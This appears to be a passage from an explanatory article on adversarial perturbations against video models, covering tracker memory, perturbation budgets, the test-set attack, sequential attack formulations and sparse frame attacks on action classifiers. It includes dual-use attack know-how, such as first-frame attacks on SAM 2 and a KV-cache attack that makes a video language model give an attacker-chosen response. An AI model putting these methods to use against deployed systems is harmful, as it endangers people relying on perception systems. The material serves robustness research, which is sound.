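# Adversarial attacks on video models that use information across frames

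## Video models and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial attack on a video model is a deliberate change to a video's pixels, usually too faint for a viewer to notice, that makes the model give a wrong output. Video models combine information from many frames, the individual images in a video, to label actions, follow and outline objects, and answer questions about footage. Some models receive a clip, which is a fixed-length run of frames, all at once, while others process a stream, whose frames arrive one by one with no fixed end. Combining frames usually improves accuracy, but it also allows a change in one frame to alter the model's output for another.

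A tracker is a model that follows one object through a video. For example, a user draws a box around a car in the first frame, and the tracker marks the car in every frame after that. An attacker who can alter the frames before they reach the tracker can add faint noise to some of them, so that the mark moves from the car to another car or a stretch of road, or disappears. *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations* (2020) described a single noise pattern, computed in 8 milliseconds, that made the trackers of that time follow a path of the attacker's choosing for a whole video.

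Trackers have improved a good deal since then but are still vulnerable to this kind of attack. In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) attacked SAM 2, a model from Meta that outlines an object and follows it through a video. On general tracking benchmarks, which are not limited to cars, SAM 2 scored 0.836 for tracking quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one noise pattern per video to every frame lowered the score to 0.420. Adding a pattern half as strong to only the first frame lowered it to 0.076. In the first-frame experiment, the tracker reported the target as absent in about 66% of frames and drifted off it in about 9%, so losing the car is more common than following the wrong one.

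Altering one frame does more damage than altering the whole video. This is probably partly because a pattern made for one frame can fit that frame exactly, while a pattern shared by all frames is a compromise. The rest of the difference comes from how the tracker stores the first frame.

### How a model carries information between frames

Clip models for action recognition usually take 16 or 32 frames at once, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020). Many use 3D convolution, in which a small filter slides over the clip in space and time. The filter is typically 3×3×3, covering three by three pixels in three neighbouring frames. One layer links a frame only to its two neighbours. A second layer, working on the output of the first, links five frames, and k layers link 2k + 1, so eight layers let one position draw on a whole 16-frame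 clip. In models that use attention, every position can draw on every other within a single layer, with weights that depend on how well the two match. Both kinds of model are in current use, and *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) includes both among its 30 classifiers.

In either design, a changed frame can affect how the model processes any other frame in the clip, including earlier ones, because the model receives the whole clip before it answers. The change doesn't affect how the model processes other clips. However, software often splits a long video into clips and combines their scores into one label, so one clip with a badly wrong score can change the result for the whole video.

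A recurrent model keeps a state, a set of numbers that it updates at every frame: $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the new frame. Because each state depends on the previous one, an old frame can influence the model indefinitely, although its influence may fade. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing effects in trackers that pass a learned vector for each object from frame to frame. Pooling evidence over many frames weakens a perturbation confined to one frame, but if an attacker manages to corrupt the state, the corruption carries over to later frames.

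They contrast this with an older design that detects objects in each frame separately and then links the detections, and they credit that design with an implicit reset at every frame. This seems too generous, because the linking stage usually contains a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position from its estimated position and velocity. Those estimates are also a recurrent state, though a very small one. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) exploited this state in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. A visible patch on the image of a car deceived the detector for two or three frames on average, and sometimes for only one, which gave the car's track a false velocity. The false track could then last up to 60 frames, or two seconds, because the software deleted a track only after 60 frames without a matching detection.

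A sliding window limits how many predictions a changed frame can affect. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) defines a sliding-window model as one whose prediction at step i depends only on the last w inputs, $x_{i-w+1}, \dots, x_i$. A changed frame $x_j$ can therefore affect only the w predictions from step j to step j + w − 1. A clip model that moves along a stream one frame at a time is a sliding-window model with w equal to the clip length. The limit does not hold if the model takes its own earlier outputs as input, because these can retain information from frames that have left the window.

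Other trackers explicitly store information from earlier frames. *SPARK* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2019) attacked trackers that cut a picture of the target, called the template, out of the first frame and look for the best match in each later frame. The template stays the same, so a change to the first frame affects matching through to the end of the video. A change to any other frame affects later frames only through the search area, which the tracker centres on its last predicted position.

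SAM 2 replaces the single template with a memory bank. *SAM 2* (2024) explains that an encoder merges the features of each frame with the mask (the outline of the object) that the model has just predicted, and stores the result for use on later frames. The bank permanently keeps the first frame, on which the user marked the object. It also holds a queue of recent frames, six in the configuration that *TinySAM 2* (2026) describes. Each frame leaves this queue after six more have arrived, but by then the model has used it to predict new masks and has stored those too, so an error can persist after the frame that caused it is gone. Shen, Liu and Ding (2026) describe errors spreading this way in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor model that still tracks with a memory.

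Researchers have disagreed about how much an attacker gains by perturbing only the first frame. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) reported that this had a limited effect on SAM 2 and that perturbing several past frames had a larger one. But when Gebremedhin and colleagues refitted that paper's attack to the first frame of each video, tracking quality fell to 0.245. This suggests that the earlier effect was limited more because the attack was weak than because SAM 2's memory was robust.

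Video language models, which answer questions about a video in text, keep a KV cache. The model turns each frame into tokens, the vectors that a transformer works on, and stores a key and a value for each. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys and adds in a weighted mix of the values. With a complete cache, every frame can influence everything that comes after it. An endless stream would overfill the cache, so the models studied in *KeyMem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) keep at most a fixed number of tokens and discard the lowest-scoring ones after every few seconds of video.

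A token can still influence a model's output after it is discarded, because the model computed the keys and values of later tokens while it was present. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (2026) tested this with an adversarial image in a conversation. With all access to the image blocked, the cache of later tokens still produced the attacker's chosen response in up to about 90% of cases in the strongest configuration. The test used a still image, but models process video frames through the same mechanism.

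When a cache is limited, one stretch of video can also affect answers about another by pushing the other out of the cache. Song and colleagues found that 20 seconds of footage with captions took up 84% of a memory meant for 8 seconds of video, and that accuracy on questions about the whole stream fell from 79.4% to 58.3%. The footage was ordinary and contained no adversarial noise.

### Adversarial examples and pixel budgets

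An adversarial example is an input $x' = x + \delta$ that is close to a normal input $x$ but on which the model gives a wrong output. The perturbation $\delta$ must be small enough to stay within a budget $\epsilon$. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as a chosen path for the tracker. This definition considers one input at a time, which suits video poorly.

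Most work on video measures the size of a perturbation with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single colour value. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and models usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. The norm doesn't limit how many values change, so a budget of 8/255 allows every red, green and blue value to move by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. For example, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

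The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so bounding it limits the total change instead of the largest one. A perturbation can be small in ℓ2 and large in ℓ∞, or the reverse. A colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 12.2. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 norm of only 1, but that change is almost 32 times the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

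For video, the perturbation budget can apply to each frame, to the sum over the sequence, or to the average. Kumar and colleagues bound the average ℓ2 change per input. Under such a bound, an attacker could leave nine out of ten frames unchanged and perturb the tenth by ten times the average.

The standard way to find a perturbation is the iterative gradient attack, which goes by the names I-FGSM (iterative fast gradient sign method) and PGD (projected gradient descent). PGD usually starts from a random perturbation within the budget; otherwise the two are much the same. The attacker chooses a loss L that grows as the model's output gets worse, and repeats one update:

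$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_k + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(x+\delta_k))\big)$$

1. Run the model on $x + \delta_k$ and compute the gradient, which tells for every colour value whether raising it would increase or decrease the loss.
2. Move every colour value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, not its size.
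3. Apply the projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$, which pulls any change larger than ε back to ε, and keep all colour values within the valid range.

For video, x can be a single frame or a whole clip. If it is a clip, one gradient computation covers all the frames together. Gebremedhin and colleagues perturbed whole videos using ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten rounds. With these settings, a value that moves in the same direction each round reaches the limit ε after four rounds, and the other six revise the pattern.

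I-FGSM rarely fails against classifiers without a defence. Plinskiy and colleagues, who treat 8/255 and 20 rounds as standard settings, report that it succeeded on 93.0% of the videos that the models had classified correctly. They tested only 100 videos of human actions, but a success rate this high leaves little doubt that the attack usually works.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient, and an attack with this access is called a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, so must estimate from many queries which changes help. Plinskiy and colleagues allow black-box attacks 200 rounds instead of 20.

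In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and uses it against another. These attacks often failed in experiments by Guo and colleagues in 2019. Perturbations that reduced one tracker's precision by 78.9 percentage points reduced that of two others, with the same overall design but different image networks, by only 6.7 and 2.0 points. Transfer appeared much stronger in the 2026 results on SAM 2, where first-frame perturbations computed on one tracker left others with a quality of 0.076 to 0.192. However, these trackers are all variants built on the same SAM 2 network, so the results provide little evidence about transfer between unrelated models.

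A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to many different frames or videos, with no further computation at the time of attack. Shen and colleagues trained one on SAM 3 with a budget of 10/255 and added it to every frame of test videos not used in training. The model's score on the DAVIS 2017 benchmark, which measures how well predicted outlines match the true ones, fell from 92.2 out of 100 to 8.4.

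### Three ways of using information across frames

Descriptions of video attacks often mention "temporal information", which can refer to three things, two about the attacker and one about the model.

A history-dependent attacker can use earlier frames to choose later changes. On a live stream there is little alternative because, as Guo and colleagues point out, when frame t arrives, the tracker has already processed all earlier frames and the later ones do not exist yet. The attacker can start from the previous frame's perturbation, which is a good starting point because neighbouring frames look alike. Their attack needed an average of 2.25 gradient rounds per frame, while a comparable attack that started afresh used ten.

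In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) used only one round per frame in a driving simulator and carried the perturbation forward for 300 frames. For trackers that relied on the YOLOv3 object detector, a combined score for finding vehicles and keeping their identities apart fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. The attack had little effect in the first frames, before the perturbation had built up. YOLOv3 processes each frame separately, so up to the detection stage only the attack used information from earlier frames. An attacker can also use earlier frames to decide when to attack. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an attacker who waits until a vehicle approaches a stop sign.

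The attacker may instead optimise all frames jointly, looking for the perturbations $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T$ that together do the most damage. The change to frame 3 can then depend on what frame 12 contains. This whole-clip attack needs the complete video beforehand, so it is realistic for a file that someone edits and then uploads, but impossible for a live camera.

The third possibility is that the model itself carries an earlier change forward through any of the channels described above. The attacker does not need to anticipate later frames for this to happen. One can test for it by altering a single frame, leaving all later frames clean, and checking whether the later outputs still change.

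An attack can exploit information the model carries between frames, use later frames to compute the perturbation, or do both, so it helps to know how much each contributes to a reported result. The first-frame experiments of Gebremedhin and colleagues allow a rough estimate in one case. When they computed the perturbation from the first frame alone, tracking quality fell from 0.836 to 0.131, and all of the damage to later frames came from what the model carried forward. When the computation could also use later frames, up to 20 in total, quality fell to 0.076. Using later frames therefore added 0.055 to a drop of 0.705. The split would be different for a clip classifier, which stores nothing after the clip ends. The attacker in this experiment also could not alter the later frames, only use them to compute the perturbation.

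## What the per-input view of robustness leaves out

Researchers usually measure robustness one input at a time. They draw an input and its correct label at random, let an attacker change the input within a budget, record the largest loss that the attacker can cause, and average over many draws. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, write this as

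$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p<\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs x and labels y, f is the model and L is the loss. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of inputs that an attacker can turn into mistakes. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker solves a separate problem for each input, and a change to one input has no effect on any other.

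The maximum loss is hard to compute, so tests report the largest loss that a particular attack found, which may be lower than the true maximum. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 defences that looked strong when first tested but weaker under better attacks. The measure is still used, for language models as well as images. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a definition of vulnerability as an average over inputs, where the attacker picks the best available attack for each input separately.

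The formula leaves out every link between frames when it is applied to single frames of a video. Applying it to clips covers the links within each clip but still leaves out those between clips.

### An attacker who repeats one mistake

Most machine learning relies on the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed. "Identically distributed" means that the examples a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. "Independent" means that one example carries no information about the next. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, pointed out that research on adversarial examples had dropped only the assumption of identical distribution. Perturbed images follow a different distribution from natural ones, but the tests still draw the starting images independently. They therefore measure the worst case over perturbations but only the average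 case over starting images.

An attacker who can choose the starting image has a much easier job. In the test-set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong, and then submits that image again and again. If the model's normal error rate is r, finding a mistake takes 1/r tries on average. With m tries in all, the error rate under attack is

$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

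If a model has an error rate of 0.02 and an attacker has 10,000 tries, the attacker needs about 50 images to find a mistake. The attacker then repeats that mistake for the other 9,950 tries, so the model is wrong about 99.5% of the time. As the number of tries grows, that percentage approaches 100% for any error rate above zero.

Defences against perturbations don't help here, because the attack doesn't perturb any images. Adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed images, often raises the error rate on unperturbed ones, so the attacker would find a mistake slightly sooner.

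Gilmer and colleagues had described the test-set attack a year earlier, in a version that stops at the first error. They recommended reducing errors on ordinary inputs and shrinking the total volume of input space in which the model is wrong. Goodfellow, a co-author, dissented within the paper, arguing that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. A one-step gradient attack produces a single point for each image. That point has no volume, but undefended models very often get it wrong.

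The 2019 paper also calculated that a model would need a normal error rate of about 1 in 10,000 to keep its error rate under attack down to 5% over 10,000 tries. Goodfellow thought that for many tasks even the best possible classifier would make more mistakes than that, because some inputs are ambiguous.

Much of this disagreement depends on how many tries the attacker gets. With 100 independent tries, an attacker has about an 87% chance of finding a mistake if the model's error rate is 2%, but less than a 10% chance if it is 0.1%. Reducing errors therefore protects well when each try is difficult or risky, such as testing a face recognition system by walking up to a guarded door. It gives little protection against someone who can upload fake pictures from anonymous accounts to see which ones a detector misses, or who can search a copy of the model at home. Goodfellow gives both sets of examples,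 so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

Goodfellow's remedy was a model that keeps changing while it is in use. Random answers are not enough if the randomness follows a fixed rule, because an attacker who finds an input on which the most likely answer is wrong will make the model err on it at least half the time. His toy example of a changing model stores every input and gives no answer if the same input appears again. This brings the error rate under attack back down to r or less, but an attacker can easily get round it by adding a little noise to each repeated input. The attacker can also use a private copy of the model to collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance, which at an error rate of 0.02 means screening about 500,000 images.

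A more basic problem with memorising inputs for video is that consecutive frames are nearly identical even without an attack. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used a history of queries to look for the long runs of similar images that black-box attackers submit. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concluded that defences of this kind were still insecure. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, warned that such detectors can mistake ordinary surveillance footage for an attack. They added a check on whether the model's scores change over time as they would during an attacker's search, and reported that it caught every attack sequence with at most 6% false alarms, compared with 42% for an earlier detector.

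The check relies on the scores of successive clean frames being independent. That seems doubtful for, say, a car driving towards the camera, where the picture and the scores both change gradually. An attacker who knows the model's weights also doesn't need to send it a series of queries.

Other researchers have built models that adjust themselves at test time. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021) described one that updates both its weights and its input, and reported a 30% relative gain in robustness. A year later Croce and colleagues re-tested nine other defences of this general type and found none significantly better than a static model. Four weakened the underlying model, and the slowest took 518 times as long to run. These tests used the per-input measure, so they don't directly show how the defences would cope with a repeated mistake. But six of the nine involve no randomness,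 and would presumably give the same wrong answer to the same image each time. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, listed defences that evolve during use among the directions few had explored.

Repeating a known mistake is different from perturbing linked frames. In the test-set attack, nothing inside the model connects one try with the next, so the model would answer the fiftieth image the same way if it had never seen the other 49. The first-frame attack on SAM 2, by contrast, works through what the model has stored. An average over independent draws misses three things the attacks share: the inputs form a series, something early in the series affects what happens later, and the damage adds up.

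The per-input view can mislead for video even when nobody is attacking. A model that misreads 2% of frames might make one isolated mistake in every 50 frames, which software can smooth over, or it might fail to detect a car for 36 seconds straight in a half-hour recording. Long runs of errors are quite likely because neighbouring frames look alike.

### The sequence problem

To describe an attack on a whole series of frames, one needs a rule for the attacker, a rule for the model and a total to maximise. Write $x_1, \dots, x_T$ for the clean frames, $\delta_t$ for the perturbation at time t, and $\hat y_t$ for the model's output. Then

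$$\delta_t = a_t(x_1,\dots,x_t;\ \delta_1,\dots,\delta_{t-1};\ \hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_{t-1})$$

$$\hat y_t = f_t(x_1+\delta_1,\ \dots,\ x_t+\delta_t)$$

$$\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(\hat y_t, y_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T)\in\mathcal{B}$$

The top line describes a history-dependent attacker, who chooses each perturbation from the frames so far, the earlier perturbations and the model's earlier outputs. An attacker who needs time to compute can't use the latest frames. In the middle line, the model's output can depend on every perturbed frame up to the present one. In the bottom line, $\mathcal{B}$ is the budget for the whole series, and the attacker looks for the strategy a with the greatest expected total loss. The maximum is now outside the average because the attacker must choose a strategy before knowing how the video will continue.

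*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes a problem of this kind for agents that learn by trial and error, such as programs that play video games from screen images. The attacker perturbs what the agent sees to minimise the agent's total reward, and can use everything that has happened so far. Two years later, Kumar and colleagues adapted the problem to streams and replaced total reward with average performance over time. They also considered a stronger attacker, who can perturb the same frame differently each time the model's window includes it.

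The per-input view of robustness rests on three assumptions. The first is that perturbing one input leaves the model's predictions for all others unchanged. The second is that the attacker has the same perturbation budget for each input and can't carry any of it over to later inputs. The third is that the attacker treats each input as if it were the only one.

These assumptions can fail one at a time. In the driving simulator attack by Wu and colleagues, the attacker had a history, but the detector made each prediction separately. An attacker who perturbs only SAM 2's first frame needs no history, but the model's predictions are linked. Inputs can also share a budget and nothing else. Kumar and colleagues mention earlier guarantees against an attacker who divides a budget among independent inputs. A defence that deals with one of these failures may therefore do nothing about the others.

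The total loss also depends on how much each frame counts. If a car misses a stop sign in one frame out of 100 and each frame counts equally, the average error is 1%, the same as for a mistake about an empty stretch of road. The loss $L_t$ has a subscript so that some moments can count more than others. Kumar and colleagues noted in 2021 that in the game Pong, the agent's moves matter much more when the ball is close to the paddle than when it is flying away. Earlier guarantees for such agents covered each move separately, and if a single move lost its guarantee, no useful guarantee remained for the final score. Kumar and colleagues instead gave a guarantee on the total score, which can hold even if some moves change.

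### Saving the budget for one frame

How much an attacker gains from waiting depends heavily on how the budget is defined. For example, a video might have 100 frames, of which only one matters, perhaps the frame used to decide whether a car brakes. In this example, each perturbation is measured by its ℓ2 norm, and the limit lets an attacker who spreads the perturbation evenly use 0.01 on each frame.

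Under a per-frame cap, waiting gains nothing, and the decisive frame still gets 0.01. A total ℓ2 budget that allows 0.01 on every frame is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.01^2} = 0.1$, and the attacker can spend all of it on the decisive frame. An average budget of 0.01 allows the sizes to add up to 1.0, so the decisive frame can get a perturbation of 1.0, a hundred times the even share. In general, with T frames and an even share of ε, the three limits are ε, √T·ε and T·ε, so the differences grow with the length of the video:

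| Type of budget | Most the attacker can use on one frame out of 100 | Most on one frame in an hour of video (108,000 frames) |
|---|---|---|
| Per-frame cap | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total ℓ2 norm | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Average over frames | 1.0 | 1,080 |

The last figure is larger than it may look, because two colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, can differ by at most about 388 in ℓ2 norm. An attacker with an average budget of 0.01 over an hour could therefore replace two whole frames with any other pictures. The average limit seems too small for a viewer to notice, but it doesn't restrict how much the attacker can change a single frame.

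Which of the three limits is best depends on the setting. A per-frame cap makes sense if someone might pause the video and look at any frame. A fixed total doesn't suit an endless stream, because the amount each frame gets when the total is spread evenly shrinks towards zero as the stream gets longer. A limit on the average avoids this but allows the large bursts just described. It could be combined with a per-frame cap. Some later work instead limits how much the perturbation can change from one frame to the next.

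Results under different budgets are hard to compare, even when the number is the same. A defence that withstands an average perturbation of 0.01 across frames has withstood attackers who could concentrate the perturbation on a few frames, which is a much stronger result than withstanding at most 0.01 on each frame.

### Is a clip simply one large input?

A good objection to all this is that one could treat the whole video as one input by joining the frames into a single long vector $X = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ and the perturbations into $\Delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T)$. The formula from the beginning then applies again. The links between frames become part of the model, the budget $\mathcal{B}$ becomes the set of allowed $\Delta$, and the sum of losses becomes the loss.

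The per-input view is enough for a finite clip that the attacker sees in full, because an attack on the whole clip needs no history. This holds as long as "input" means the clip and the budget covers the clip as a whole.

The objection even applies to some attackers who react as they go. Whatever such an attacker does to a recorded video, the result is some Δ within the budget. A deterministic model that answers correctly for every allowed Δ therefore also answers correctly against a history-dependent attacker. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) makes the same observation about algorithms that process long streams of data. A deterministic algorithm that is correct on every possible stream is also correct on streams that an attacker makes up along the way.

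The per-input view is harder to apply to open-ended video streams. A traffic camera that runs for a year produces one very long input rather than thousands of independent inputs to average over, and the model has to answer long before that input is complete. One can cut the stream into clips and measure robustness on each, but a model with memory may carry an error from one clip into the next, and an attacker whose perturbation budget is shared across clips can use less of it on one clip and more on another.

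For causal attackers, who see only the present and past frames, treating the video as one input exaggerates the danger. Suppose a video has two frames and the attacker can afford to perturb only one. Either frame is equally likely to be the decisive one, and nobody can tell which until the second frame arrives. An attacker with the finished video succeeds every time. A live attacker has to decide on the first frame without knowing, and succeeds half the time, whether by striking at once or by waiting. The one-input formula gives a risk of 100% where the real risk is 50%. More generally, for a model without randomness and a recorded video,

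$$\max_a\, \mathbb{E}\,[\text{total loss}]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,\big[\max_{\Delta\in\mathcal{B}} \text{total loss}\big]$$

where the left side is the live attacker and the right side is the attacker who knows the whole video.

The size of this gap depends on how well the attacker can judge when to attack. Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adversarial Attacks*, compared this choice to the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The best strategy for a single choice is to reject about the first 37% and then accept the first candidate who is better than all of those. In a long series, this finds the best candidate about 37% of the time, while an employer who could see all the candidates first would always find the best.

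When an attacker can attack several inputs, having to decide on each one as it arrives can lower the success rate only slightly. In one 2021 experiment, the attacker could attack ten images from the CIFAR-10 test set and used a substitute model to judge which ones were vulnerable. The target classifiers had been adversarially trained. Attacks on random images succeeded 31.9% of the time, compared with 91.5% when the best rule chose images as they arrived. An attacker who knew the target's losses on all the images in advance reached 100%.

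However, those images were unrelated and came in random order. Real video is more predictable. For example, a stop sign grows larger as the car approaches. Some attacks on live video try to forecast the coming frames, and an attacker on the road might therefore do better than the secretary problem suggests.

Randomness in the model causes the opposite error, where the one-input view makes the system look safer than it is. A randomised algorithm may be right with high probability on every stream fixed in advance and still fail when the attacker can react to its outputs. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, explain why using an algorithm that estimates the sum of the squares of a long list of numbers without storing the list. It gives each position in the list a secret random sign, +1 or −1, multiplies each number by its sign, and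 keeps only the running total. On average, the square of that total equals the sum of the squares.

An attacker who sees each estimate of the sum of squares can work out how the signs relate to each other. The attacker puts a 1 in the first position, which gives an estimate of 1, and then puts a 1 in the second. The estimate becomes 4 if the two signs agree or 0 if they differ. If they differ, the attacker changes the second number to −1, which brings the estimate to 4, and then moves on to the third position. After 100 positions, the true sum of squares is 100, but the estimate is 10,000. A list of numbers fixed in advance, without knowledge of the signs, could not reliably produce this error.

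*Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming* (2021) proves that, for at least one problem, any algorithm that withstands such attackers, however well designed, needs vastly more memory than one that only has to handle streams fixed in advance. For several other problems, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues found robust algorithms that need only slightly more memory.

Although a video model is very different from a running total, the same difficulty appears with some defences that add random noise to every frame. An ordinary neural network uses no randomness when it processes a frame, but with these defences the attacker sees how the model responded to earlier noise and can choose the next perturbation accordingly. Kumar and colleagues showed in 2021 that the standard proof for noise-based defences doesn't apply to such attackers, and they had to prove a new version that does.

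The per-input view fails most completely when the model's outputs affect what the camera records next. If a perturbed frame makes a car brake, the following frames show a different stretch of road than they otherwise would have. The attacker then has no fixed video X to perturb, because each new frame depends on what the attacker did to the earlier ones.

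## Optimising one perturbation over a whole clip

A whole-clip attack computes the perturbations for all frames together, from a single loss on the model's answer. Unlike separate losses for each frame, this joint loss reflects how the model uses differences between frames. Suppose a simple model detects motion by subtracting a spot's brightness in frame 1 from its brightness in frame 2, and the budget allows a change of 8 steps per frame. An attacker who uses an image classifier to attack each frame separately might find that brightening the spot confuses the classifier, and so brighten it by 8 in both frames. This leaves the difference and the motion detector's output unchanged. The gradient of the joint loss has opposite signs in the two frames, so a joint attacker darkens the spot by 8 in frame 1 and brightens it by 8 in frame 2, which shifts the difference by 16.

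Running the attack for several rounds also helps. After the first round, the gradient for frame 3 depends on the perturbations already in the other frames, so the attack adjusts each frame's perturbation to the others.

With the same budget for each frame, the best joint perturbation does at least as much damage as any perturbations chosen separately for each frame, because the joint attacker could choose those same perturbations. But gradient search doesn't always find the best joint perturbation.

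### A penalty that leaves whole frames unchanged

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, wanted to perturb as few frames as possible, which makes an attack harder to notice and cheaper to compute. They attacked action classifiers in which a convolutional network reads each frame, a recurrent network carries information from frame to frame, and an average over all frames gives the label. With X for the clip and Δ for the perturbations $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T$, their attack solves

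$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\delta_t\|_2\;-\;\log\big(1-p_y(X+\Delta)\big)$$

$p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The logarithmic part adds about 4.6 to the total when $p_y$ is 0.99 and only about 0.1 when $p_y$ is 0.1, so minimising the total pushes $p_y$ down. The sum in front is the ℓ2,1 norm, which adds up the ℓ2 norms of the perturbation in each frame. The constant λ sets how heavily the perturbation's size is weighted relative to the logarithmic part. There is no cap ε on the size, so it can vary from video to video.

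A clip of three frames shows why this penalty leaves whole frames unchanged. Suppose the attacker has to lower the model's score by 6 points, and a perturbation of size 1 lowers it by 3 points in frame 1, by 2 in frame 2 and by 1 in frame 3. Each row of the table is enough to reach 6 points:

| Size of the perturbation in frames 1, 2 and 3 | ℓ2,1 norm | ℓ2 norm of the whole clip |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
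| 1.29, 0.86, 0.43 | 2.57 | 1.60 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 | 1.73 |

A unit of perturbation adds the same amount to the ℓ2,1 norm in any frame, so the attacker can keep the norm smallest by putting all of the perturbation in the frame where it does the most damage. The ordinary ℓ2 norm squares the size of each frame's perturbation before adding them. A small change to an untouched frame then adds very little (0.1 squared is 0.01), so the solution with the smallest norm uses all three frames. Within a frame, the ℓ2,1 norm also squares the pixel changes before adding them, so the perturbation spreads over many pixels of the few frames it uses.

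In real models, the damage from a frame usually levels off as its perturbation grows, and several frames may contribute. In general, a frame's perturbation can stay at exactly zero if the gradient of the loss for that frame has an ℓ2 norm below λ, because a small change there would increase the penalty by more than it improves the loss.

The ℓ2 norm has no derivative at zero, so Wei and colleagues started every value of the perturbation at 0.0001. The optimiser then shrank the perturbation in most frames to nearly zero, but not exactly zero. To leave frames completely unchanged, they added a mask that multiplies the perturbation by 1 in chosen frames and by 0 in the rest.

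### How early perturbations spread in a recurrent model

In the resulting videos, most of the perturbation was in the early frames. In one clip of a crawling baby, the last 20 frames were almost unperturbed, but the model labelled each of them as basketball. The early frames were probably perturbed most because frame 1 can influence the recurrent network's output at all 40 frames, while frame 40 can influence only the last. The penalty can't explain the pattern, because the ℓ2,1 norm stays the same if the frames are reordered. Perturbations under an ordinary ℓ2 penalty also shrank over the course of the clip, which fits the explanation based on the recurrent network.

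Wei and colleagues then used the mask to confine the perturbation to the first few frames, on test videos from UCF101, a collection of 101 kinds of human action:

| Frames perturbed, out of 40 | Videos misclassified | Mean perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

Perturbing one frame changed the label of most videos. However, the mean perturbation was about 28 times as large as in the attack on all 40 frames, so these results don't compare attacks with perturbations of equal size. The influence of the early frames also faded. With eight frames perturbed, the model returned to the correct label for the last four frames in one of the four videos that the paper shows in detail.

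Another experiment compared types of model, with the first 20 of 40 frames perturbed. The attack changed the label of every video for two recurrent networks designed for long memory (LSTM and GRU), and of 95.2% for a simpler recurrent network. A model that averaged the frames and had no memory misclassified 87.3%. The paper concludes that long memory makes a model easier to attack. But when half the frames are perturbed, their wrong scores can outweigh the correct scores of the other half without any propagation. The wrong labels on clean frames are much better evidence that propagation happens.

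Perturbing fewer frames also saves the attacker time. One round of the computation took 2.85 seconds for 40 frames and 0.09 seconds for one.

### Convolutional models use frames unevenly

By 2021, convolutional models had largely replaced recurrent ones in action recognition. These models have no state that carries an early change forward, so it was unclear whether perturbing a few frames would still work. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Just One Moment*, tested the sparse attack on three convolutional models and compared it with an attack of their own, which runs I-FGSM on a single frame. They used 4,000 videos from Kinetics-400, a standard set of 400 human actions, and clips of 32 frames. The table gives the percentage of videos misclassified:

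| Model | One frame, ε = 2/255 | One frame, ε = 8/255 | One frame, ε = 16/255 | Sparse attack from 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83 | 99 | 100 | 81 |
| SlowFast | 73 | 96 | 98 | 72 |
| ir-CSN | 60 | 91 | 97 | 68 |

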